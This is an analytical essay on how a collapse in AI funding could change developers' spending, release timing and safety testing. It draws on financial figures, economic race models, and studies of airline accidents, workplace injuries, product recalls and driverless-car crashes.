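Unlike Anthropic, CoreWeave made an operating profit, but it paid four times that amount, $846 million, in net interest. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on property and equipment, while its business generated $5.6 billion in cash. Lenders and investors had to supply most of the other $18 billion. If they stopped, CoreWeave would have to halt most of its building.

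Anthropic could go for years without new funding. The $216 billion in the table would cover the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 three times over, even without revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, and costs other than computing stayed at roughly $23 billion (excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations), Anthropic would then be short by about $58 billion a year. At that rate, the $216 billion would last between three and four years.

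Revenue could also fall. Usage-based sales, which customers can reduce without cancelling a contract, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A recession that led employers to limit their use of AI could therefore hurt a cash-rich developer more than a bad month in the stock market would.

CoreWeave can still borrow, but only for some projects. In late November its banks began selling a $4.3 billion loan secured on AI chips and a contract to supply Meta, according to NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta*. Lenders wanted a return of 7% to 7.5%, or about $310 million a year, compared with almost $700 million at the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Investors had offered more than $10 billion by 3 December, which let the company reduce the rate. CoreWeave's chief executive has said it won't take on more unsecured debt while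 rates are this high.

Lenders are still willing to finance data centres when a rich customer has promised to use them. A developer that loses money is a less convincing customer. CoreWeave, for instance, has contracts worth about $22 billion with OpenAI, so doubts about OpenAI's revenue extend to CoreWeave's. If credit stays tight, the capacity that builders start now will probably go to companies like Meta more often than to developers that depend on outside funding. Such developers can still find capacity. On 1 December, Hut 8, which owns data centres, announced a $7.2 billion lease to a frontier developer that it did not name.

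### Would an AI bust cause a recession?

A developer with large reserves can survive a funding downturn more easily if its customers keep spending, so it matters whether a collapse in AI investment would cause a recession. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that if the AI bubble bursts, it "will almost surely cause a recession". He expects one worse than the slump after the dot-com boom, with high unemployment for several years, though he is unsure how deep it would be. The consultancy Capital Economics expects slower growth without a recession, and the research firm TS Lombard expects a mild downturn.

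The effect on the wider economy depends heavily on how far share prices fall and how long they stay down. A common rule of thumb is that households spend two to four cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A permanent loss of $4 trillion, the amount lost in the week of Anthropic's listing, would then reduce annual spending by $80 billion to $160 billion, or at most about half a per cent of US output, which the economy could absorb. A lasting loss of $20 trillion would reduce it by up to 2.5% of output, not counting the fall in data-centre construction, and a recession would be hard to avoid. The United States imports many of the chips and servers in its data centres, so some of the lost orders would fall on foreign factories, which would limit the damage to the US economy.

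The Federal Reserve may also have less room to help than it did after the dot-com boom. In 2001 it cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In late November 2026, inflation by the Fed's preferred measure was 3.8%, and traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Fed would raise rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). This supports Krugman's more pessimistic view of what would follow a bust.

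The figures available at the start of December don't show a recession beginning. US manufacturing had expanded for 11 months in a row, and job openings in October were the highest since May 2024. But data-centre builders were still spending money they had raised earlier, so these figures are better evidence against a recession in 2026 than against one in 2027. For now, the forecasts of Capital Economics and TS Lombard fit events better than Krugman's, because the sell-off ended after a few weeks and hasn't become a collapse.

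### Fewer models, but sooner

A loss of funding can delay models that a developer has yet to train while hastening the release of those it has already trained. If a model needs $C$ chip-months of training, and a developer with $K$ chips devotes a share $s$ of them to it, training takes

$$\text{months} = \frac{C}{sK}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of them to train a model that needs 240,000 chip-months, so training takes four months. In a funding downturn, the developer gives up 20,000 rented chips and moves others to serving paying customers, leaving only 40% of the remaining 80,000 to train the model. The same run now takes seven and a half months, almost twice as long, although the developer has lost only a fifth of its chips.

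The developer also has a finished model that it had planned to test for three months before release. It has already paid for the training and gets nothing back until it sells access. If it needs money badly, it might release this model after one month instead of three. (The next section works out when that would pay.)

| | Original plan | After losing funding |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the finished model | Month 3 | Month 1 |
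| Training of the next model | Months 3 to 7 | Months 3 to 10.5 |
| Release of the next model | Month 10 | Month 13.5 |
| Gap between releases | 7 months | 12.5 months |

The gap between the two releases grows by five and a half months, but testers get no extra evaluation time. They lose two months of testing on the first model and still have three months for the second, because they can't test a near-final version until training is almost over. They could use the wait to prepare better tests if the developer keeps paying them.

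The gap between models might not grow if the developer trains a smaller model. Half as much training would take under four months, even with the reduced number of chips. A smaller model might also suit the employers who are already switching to cheaper ones.

Developers kept releasing models during the sell-off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Amazon and Nvidia announced new models around the start of December. But developers must have done most of the work on these models before investors pulled back, so the releases can't show how a shortage of money affects training. Later gaps between releases will be hard to interpret too, because money isn't the only thing that delays training. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it had more than $100 billion in reserve.

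## How does a downturn change a developer's choice of release date?

After training a model, a developer must decide how many weeks to spend testing it. Each week of testing lowers the chance of a costly incident after release, such as criminals using the model to break into a customer's systems. But until release, the developer earns nothing from the model and may lose customers to a rival. A downturn can change both the cost of waiting and the cost of an incident, so it can make the release earlier or later.

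### What a week of testing is worth

Suppose an untested model has a probability $p$ of causing an incident, and $t$ weeks of testing and fixing reduce that to $pe^{-kt}$, where $k$ measures how fast testing removes risk. An incident costs the developer $L$, and each week of delay costs it $c$. The total expected cost is

$$C(t) = ct + pLe^{-kt}.$$

Another week is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than $c$. After $t$ weeks the expected loss is falling at a rate of $kpLe^{-kt}$ a week, and this rate shrinks because testers find the easy problems first. The developer should release the model when the rate has dropped to $c$, which happens at

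$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kpL}{c}.$$

If $kpL$ is no more than $c$, testing costs more than it saves from the start, so releasing at once is cheapest.

In this invented example, $p$ is 0.2, $k$ is 0.25, an incident costs $4bn and each week of delay costs $50m. The first week of testing lowers the expected loss by $177m, the sixth by $51m and the seventh by $39m, so the developer stops after about five and a half weeks. The table compares this with three kinds of downturn.

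| | Cost of a week's delay | Loss from an incident | Testing time | Chance of an incident at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | $50m | $4bn | 5.5 weeks | 5% |
| Weak demand | $25m | $4bn | 8.3 weeks | 2.5% |
| Weak demand, and owners with only $1bn to lose | $25m | $1bn | 2.8 weeks | 10% |
| Shortage of cash | $100m | $4bn | 2.8 weeks | 10% |

When demand is weak, a developer tests for longer because each week of delay loses it fewer sales. A shortage of cash shortens testing. A developer that needs the new model's revenue to pay its suppliers may have to borrow at a very high rate or sell shares cheaply to get through a delay, so each week of delay costs it more than the lost sales.

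In this example, each halving of $c$ adds 2.8 weeks of testing and each halving of $L$ removes 2.8 weeks, as long as some testing is still worthwhile. If a downturn reduces both in the same proportion, the release date doesn't change. In the third row, $c$ has halved but $L$ has fallen by three-quarters, so testing gets shorter. If demand had held up and only $L$ had fallen, the developer would have done no testing.

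The same numbers apply to the developer described earlier, which considered releasing a finished model after one month of testing instead of three. The extra two months would lower the chance of an incident from 6.8% to 0.8%, which is worth $240m, or about $28m a week. Releasing after one month is cheaper than releasing after three if each week of delay costs more than that.

Layoffs among testers reduce $k$. If the developer in the first row loses half its testing capacity and $k$ falls to 0.125, the best testing time is still 5.5 weeks, but the chance of an incident at release doubles to 10%. If $k$ falls to a quarter of its original value, a week of testing costs more than it saves, and $t^*$ drops to zero.

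### Owners with little left to lose

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer is worth $9bn and owes its lenders $5bn, which leaves $4bn for the shareholders. If an incident costs the company $4bn, the shareholders bear all of it. If a downturn first reduces the company's value to $6bn, the shares are worth only $1bn, and the same incident leaves $2bn to repay debts of $5bn. The shareholders lose $1bn and the lenders lose $3bn, so $L$ has fallen by three-quarters for the people who control the release.

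Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, give the example of an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and borrows $100m. The entrepreneur would be drawn to ventures with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because the creditors would bear most of the losses. A release with little testing is a gamble with better odds, since usually nothing goes wrong and the developer gains a few weeks of sales.

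Jensen and Meckling also mention a related argument by Myers, that a firm in debt may turn down profitable projects when the benefits would go to its lenders. A month of testing can be such a project, because shareholders give up that month's sales while lenders get much of the protection that testing provides.

Lenders can anticipate this behaviour. According to Jensen and Meckling, they will lend less for the same promised repayment or write conditions into the loan, so the owners bear the expected cost when they borrow. But conditions that fully protected lenders would have to cover most of the firm's operations, and few lenders could judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate. A higher interest rate also compensates only lenders who foresaw the risk. The incentive to gamble is therefore probably strongest at a company that borrowed in good times and then lost much of its value.

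AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares, which weakens the argument. However, a long-term computing contract acts partly like debt, because the developer owes fixed payments and its suppliers lose money if it fails. Anthropic's shareholders still have a lot to lose, so the argument applies more to a developer close to running out of money.

An incident also reduces future sales, which matter less to a firm that may not survive to make them. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, analyse how debt affects a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Phillips and Sertsios (2011) tested the theory on airlines in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* They explain that customers can't fully judge quality when they buy, so a firm can cut quality and earn more until they notice. If the firm then defaults,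 its lenders bear the lost business. They describe the cut as an "involuntary loan from consumers". The mechanism fits safety testing well, since a customer can see what a model does in a demonstration but not how hard the developer looked for faults.

Suppose $3bn of the $4bn loss in normal times is lost future sales. If the developer has a 50% chance of closing anyway, its owners count only half of those sales, so $L$ falls to $2.5bn. The best testing time falls from 5.5 weeks to 3.7, even if no lender shares the loss.

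Maksimovic and Titman find that debt may strengthen the incentive to maintain quality at firms whose assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. A likely reason is that the owners of a debt-free firm could cut quality, take the profit and then sell the assets, whereas at a firm with debt the proceeds of the sale would go to lenders. A developer that rents its chips and depends on its researchers has less to sell. Phillips and Sertsios expect the incentive to recover once a firm is under bankruptcy protection, because its managers want to keep their customers and have to convince a judge that the business is viable. By this reasoning, a developer is most likely to cut testing while it is still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

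A shortage of money can also make an incident more costly. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $2bn in a good market. In a downturn, the same incident would scare off investors the developer needs and wipe out its shares' entire $4bn value. This doubles $L$ and adds 2.8 weeks of testing. A developer that is still valuable but depends on its next funding round may therefore become more careful in a downturn.

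### Losses to other people

$L$ includes only what the developer loses. If criminals use its model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear much of the harm. Suppose an incident in the example costs outsiders a further $12bn. If the full $16bn is counted, the best testing period in normal times is 11.1 weeks, twice as long as the developer would choose.

A downturn can widen the gap between the testing time that is best when all the harm is counted and the time a developer chooses. With weak demand, delay costs less, so the best testing time rises to 13.9 weeks. But a developer whose owners have only $1bn to lose still releases after 2.8 weeks, so the gap grows from 5.5 weeks to 11.

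Courts can make developers pay for harm to others, but only up to the value of their assets. A firm without enough assets to compensate its victims fully is "judgment-proof", a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses for frontier AI. Lawsuits therefore deter a developer less as its assets shrink. Insurance could restore some of that deterrence, because a premium that reflects the risk makes the developer pay for expected harm in advance. But a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay, so the law would have to require insurance.

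### Racing against other developers

Delay hurts a developer largely because of its rivals, who also decide how much to test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-h$, where $h$ is the enmity between teams.

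In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $sh$. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when $s = \mu/(hn)$, so

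$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{hn},$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least $hn$.

The model doesn't include money, but a downturn could plausibly change both $n$ and $h$. With four teams, $\mu = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 50%. If two teams run out of money and leave the race, the chance falls to zero. But if investors will now finance only the leader, losing the race could ruin a team. If that raises $h$ to 1, the chance of disaster returns to 50%, because the two remaining teams have more to lose by coming second and so take the same risks as before.

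If teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $h$, up to a maximum of 1. This version is closer to the present, since developers can study the models their rivals have released. The failure of a developer in fifth place doesn't change the leader's safety level. If the runner-up fails, the lead grows and the leader chooses a higher safety level, unless it is already at the maximum. For example, with $h = 0.5$, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A funding downturn that weakened the leader could instead shrink its lead and make the race more dangerous.

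Fewer teams can also mean more risk. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety and strong ones don't need to, and a weak team is more likely to win when it has few competitors. With $\mu = 5$ and $h = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Both are low because capability matters much more than risk-taking.

### Revenue during the race

Developers also earn money while they compete, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes these earnings in its model of a race with many rounds. A team that skips safety measures avoids their cost and works $s$ times as fast ($s > 1$), but has a probability $q$ of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some teams always take safety measures, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Over time, teams tend to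 imitate whichever approach earns more.

When the final prize is much larger than the revenue along the way, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if $q$ is above $1 - 1/s$. But an unsafe team beats a safe one to the whole prize, so imitation favours safety only if $q$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When $q$ is between the two, teams end up acting unsafely even though they would all do better if they all acted safely.

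The upper threshold rises to 94% with five teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that cuts corners and wins. The same formula gives 88% for three teams. At a setback risk of 85%, all the teams would therefore still cut corners if a downturn reduced the field from five to three, but a fall to two would favour safety.

When the prize is remote, safe behaviour usually wins in the model, but a recession could still undermine it by cutting teams' ordinary revenue. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, two teams share a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each team 1. If neither gets caught cutting corners, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. The safe pair does better if the chance of a setback is above 50%. If a recession halves the market to 2 while safety costs the same, the safe teams earn nothing,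 and the unsafe pair does better unless a setback is certain.

Scarce funding could also, in principle, slow the race enough for current revenue to matter more than the prize, but doubling the number of rounds would not be enough in Han and colleagues' standard short race. The prize in that race is worth 25 times as much per round as the market. With twice as many rounds, it would still be worth more than 12 times as much, and speed would still dominate.

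### One developer slows down, or all of them do

A funding downturn may hit one developer much harder than others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can help analyze this, although it models how much computing developers devote to research, not how long they test a finished model. In the model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake, so each bears only part of the risk its own speed creates. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three competing developers take 18 months to get through a period of rapid progress, compared with 69 if they follow a common rule.

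If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. A cash shortage at a single developer would probably have a similar effect, while a shortage that limited every developer's computing would be closer to a rule that applied to all of them. Even then, the delay might reduce danger less than it does in Gan's model, where time helps largely because safety research continues. Developers short of money might cut that research too.

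These models assume that competitors respond to incentives in a fairly calculating way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

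In one of the main comparisons that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. If developers behave the same way, a downturn that leaves some of them behind could matter more than one that changes how much they would lose from an incident. But the players were not executives with a company to protect, and the exploratory results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

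### What the models leave out

None of the race models includes investors, loans or a budget, so this section infers the effects of a downturn by changing the models' inputs. Nobody has tested these effects as predictions. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with one winner. A developer that falls behind a rival in the spring can try again with another release in the autumn, which should make losing less harmful than it is in their model.

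The release-date formula assumes that risk falls smoothly with each week of testing. But stopping a few days too soon can leave a fix unchecked, as in the earlier testing-cycle example. If a full cycle takes four weeks, testing for only 2.8 weeks may reduce risk by much less than the formula implies.

Developers can also release a model to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release with a period in which only defenders can use the new model and attackers must use the previous generation. In its calibrated example, the restricted period is better across the range of costs considered. Early sales to selected customers could also help a developer short of cash, though those customers could still suffer an incident. If early sales reduced the cost of delaying the wider release from $100m a week to $50m, the developer would test for 5.5 weeks before that release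 instead of 2.8.

The most important omission is that testing may reveal a fault serious enough to stop the release. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that is certain to cause a $4bn incident and would take 12 weeks to fix. At $50m a week, the fix would cost $600m, so finding the fault would save $3.4bn. A test certain to find it would be worth 10% of that, or $340m, which would cover nearly seven weeks of delay.

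Now suppose the developer is short of cash, so that a week's delay costs $100m, and its owners have only $1bn left to lose. The repair would cost $1.2bn, more than they could lose in an incident. They would release the model even if they knew about the fault, so the test is worth nothing to them. The test could even harm them, because a record that they knew about the fault would strengthen a later lawsuit. A developer in this position has a reason to avoid even cheap, quick tests if they might find something serious.

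## Do firms in financial trouble cut back on safety?

The argument that a developer short of money will test less comes from theoretical models, and nobody has published data on AI developers that could check it. In other industries, economists have compared accidents, injuries and product recalls at financially healthy and weak firms. In most of these studies, the weaker firms were somewhat less safe.

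### Airlines with low profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airline accidents (events that kill or seriously injure someone or badly damage an aircraft) are hard to hide, so the records are good. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident is expensive and could itself have lowered profits in the year it happened.

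A profit margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the effect was larger and more precisely estimated. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise merely because well-run airlines are both more profitable and safer than badly run ones.

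When each airline was compared with itself over time, the same improvement in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines and no clear change at large ones. Accidents are too rare to prove that small and large airlines differ, so Rose also looked at "incidents", dangerous events that ended without serious harm. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin at a small airline went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but this is hard to interpret because airlines have some choice about what to report.

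Rose's method also removes any effect that all airlines shared in a given year, so it can show whether a struggling airline is less safe than its competitors, but not whether flying becomes more dangerous in a recession.

Madsen's later study covered 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because an airline just short of its goal can reach it with a few small savings, while one far below can't and has less reason to try. Rose's model assumes that profit always affects accident rates in the same direction, so it could not have shown this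 pattern.

Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, and that bankruptcy affected service quality differently from distress. But baggage handling is weak evidence about safety, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces standards for maintenance and training that don't exist for baggage.

### Injuries at firms with more debt

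The largest of these studies, Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms, giving 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (again one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to cause at least a day off work were 6.5% higher. This change is modest, but it is larger than earlier estimates of the effect on injuries of a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

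Injuries rose after debt rose, not before, so the cost of past injuries probably didn't create the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still don't consider this strong evidence of cause and effect, so they looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
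| Higher oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of firms that also produced oil | 8.4% fewer |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those of firms with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more |

The percentages are for a very large change in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a firm's assets. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that the tax holiday and the credit freeze moved cash flow by less than a third of that, so the injury rate actually changed by roughly 2% to 4%.

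The credit freeze is the event most like a downturn, but it is the weakest of the three tests. The firms with debt falling due were in different industries from the comparison firms, and the two groups' injury rates had been following different trends. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the comparison several times, each time matching the groups on one characteristic or on the earlier trend. Injuries rose more at the firms with debt falling due every time, though in one version the difference could have been due to chance. The oil test is limited because only 19 firms were affected. Still, a shortage of money is the most likely cause, because any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events.

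Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets kept them from putting safety measures in place. Safety spending is easy to cut because the benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare, so a manager can't easily show investors what the money bought. Some measures also slow production. For example, requiring workers to lock a faulty machine until someone repairs it keeps the machine idle for longer. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

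Not every study finds that firms in financial trouble cut back on safety. Filer and Golbe reported in 2003 that US firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, but their sample was small and they didn't compare each firm with itself over time. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest another explanation for the conflicting results. Firms short of money may save on things that affect injuries but that inspectors don't penalise. An AI developer could do the same by running every test its safety policy lists while giving testers less time to draw out the model's full capabilities.

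### Recalls and pressure from lenders

Product recalls are a closer parallel to a faulty AI model, because the people at risk are customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Part of the evidence comes from sudden, industry-wide losses of cash flow, which makes it less likely that bad management caused both the debt and the defects.

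A recall happens only if someone finds the defect and the firm acts on it. Careful firms may recall products sooner, and firms short of cash may delay. If distressed firms delay recalls, the gap in actual defects between them and healthy firms is larger than the gap in recalls.

Lenders' influence may reduce safety in practice, although they could in theory use loan conditions to protect it. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders gain power over how managers run it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces then become less safe for rank-and-file employees, and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Lenders who could judge an AI developer's safety tests might be more careful, because an incident with a frontier model, unlike a warehouse worker's injury, could leave the borrower unable to repay them.

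A little evidence also supports the argument about owners with almost nothing left to lose. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, who found some sign that debt affects airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets.

### Why recorded accidents fall in recessions

Recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions, the opposite of what one might expect if financial trouble makes firms less safe. Researchers have known about this pattern since at least 1938, and there are two main explanations. Work may become safer in a slump because people work more slowly, do less overtime and have fewer inexperienced new colleagues. Or accidents may happen as often as before, but workers report fewer of them because they fear losing their jobs when new ones are scarce.

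Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, used deaths to test whether work becomes safer in recessions or workers just report fewer injuries. Fatal accidents can't be hidden the way a strained back can, so if work became safer, deaths should fall along with injuries. In data from 16 rich countries, non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal ones did not. Working hours and employment growth, which should matter if tired or inexperienced workers cause the accidents, had no effect either. Boone and van Ours conclude that non-fatal accidents follow the business cycle because of changes in reporting rather than safety, leaving slower work to explain almost none of the pattern.

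That conclusion may be a little too strong, because deaths are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to see. At the western European rates for 2004, a million workers would have about 32,000 accidents a year that keep someone off work for more than three days, and 38 deaths. If slower work reduced both by 5%, there would be 1,600 fewer accidents but only two fewer deaths, and a count of 38 often varies by six or more by chance. Combining data from 16 countries makes a small change easier to detect, but slower work could still explain part of the fall.

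Later evidence on individual workers supports the reporting explanation. Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011), in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, followed male blue-collar workers in Austria from 2000 to 2006. Those who reported an accident were more likely to be fired later, so the fear of reporting was justified. When dismissals at a firm looked likely, workers reported fewer moderate accidents but no fewer severe ones, which are hard to hide.

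When workers don't report accidents, more accidents can follow. In the model that Boone and colleagues use, an employer that hears about an accident may pay to prevent the next one. A hospital might give a nurse who hurt her back a device for lifting patients, but only if she reports the injury. By the same reasoning, engineers at an AI company that is laying people off may be slower to report a problem that would delay a launch, although nobody appears to have studied this.

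Under-reporting also affects the research on debt, because Cohn and Wardlaw counted the injuries that employers recorded. If staff at heavily indebted firms feared for their jobs and did not report some injuries, the real increase was larger than 5.6%.

Recorded accidents can also fall while each hour of work becomes more dangerous. If a slump reduces hours worked by 10% and cost-cutting raises injuries per hour by 5%, total injuries fall by 5.5%. A drop in reported AI incidents during a recession would be just as ambiguous, since employers might be using AI less.

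### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer precedent because companies tested AI systems in public, where they could hurt people who had not agreed to take part. But there are only a few cases, and money played a different role in each.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

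The software did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, since the two could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

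That left the safety of the test to the operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber had used two operators per car until the autumn of 2017, then removed the second. It could check on operators with a camera inside the car but rarely did. The division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight.

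The NTSB did not mention money in its statement of cause, and claims about financial pressure come from the press. The New York Times' *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (2018) reported, from internal documents and unnamed sources, that the team was preparing a demonstration for Uber's new chief executive, who had considered closing the programme, and that its cars struggled to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions. If that is right, the team feared losing its internal funding. But Uber as a whole could still raise money and had completed a large investment deal led by SoftBank two months before the crash. Removing the second operator saved wages, though Uber said that person's main job had been to record data.

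In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 on what the company had told regulators. Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day, but they relied mostly on a video to show it, and internet problems interrupted the playback. The law firm found no evidence that they intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. Because the firm worked for Cruise and focused on disclosure, its report is not an independent assessment of whether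 the cars had been ready for the road.

The New York Times reported in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) that some employees thought Cruise had put speed ahead of safety as it competed with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Cruise was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, but GM was still funding it, so competition for market share is a more plausible source of pressure than a lack of cash.

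Cruise's cash shortage came after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and by the end of the year the chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Cruise's owner, GM, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The fines came to roughly $2 million, but losing the permits and the trust of regulators and GM cost Cruise far more. In a statistical study, a case like this could look like evidence that financial trouble leads to accidents, even though the accident came first.

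**Argo AI** is the clearest example of a funding downturn, and it didn't end in a crash. The company, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, started running cars without a safety driver in Miami and Austin in May 2022 and closed that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford had concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, and moved its spending to systems that assist a human driver.

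No public investigation appears to have examined whether Argo cut back on safety in its last months, but the loss of funding did take its cars off the road. Something similar happened at Uber, which handed its driverless division to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, after the pandemic had reduced demand for rides.

These cases suggest that a company can neglect safety while it has plenty of money, and that a loss of funding may end a project before the company resorts to reckless releases. The second outcome is more likely when a rich parent pays for a product that is years from making a profit. Ford could save money at once by closing Argo, because robotaxis brought in almost no revenue. But an AI developer that depends on sales of its models would lose much of its income if it stopped releasing them.

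### How far the results apply to AI developers

An ordinary drop in profits or rise in debt was associated with 6% or 7% more accidents or injuries. These effects are smaller than those in the previous section's invented example, where a shortage of cash doubled the chance of an incident. But they are averages across firms that were mostly far from bankruptcy, so they are a reasonable guide to a developer having a bad year but not to one with two months of cash left.

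Rose found no clear effect at large airlines, and suggests that they may find it easier to raise money or that the FAA may supervise them more closely. Rose's data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for the largest AI developers. If money is the reason, a cash-rich developer such as Anthropic should also be able to protect its testing in a downturn, but if the reason is supervision, size is less reassuring, because no agency inspects AI developers as thoroughly as the FAA inspects airlines.

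AI developers short of money are probably more tempted to cut back on safety than the firms in the injury studies. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many caveats, that an injury costs a firm about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Firms short of money let injuries rise despite this cost. People harmed by a criminal who uses an AI model can't demand higher pay for the risk and usually have no contract with the developer, so the developer pays for less of the harm.

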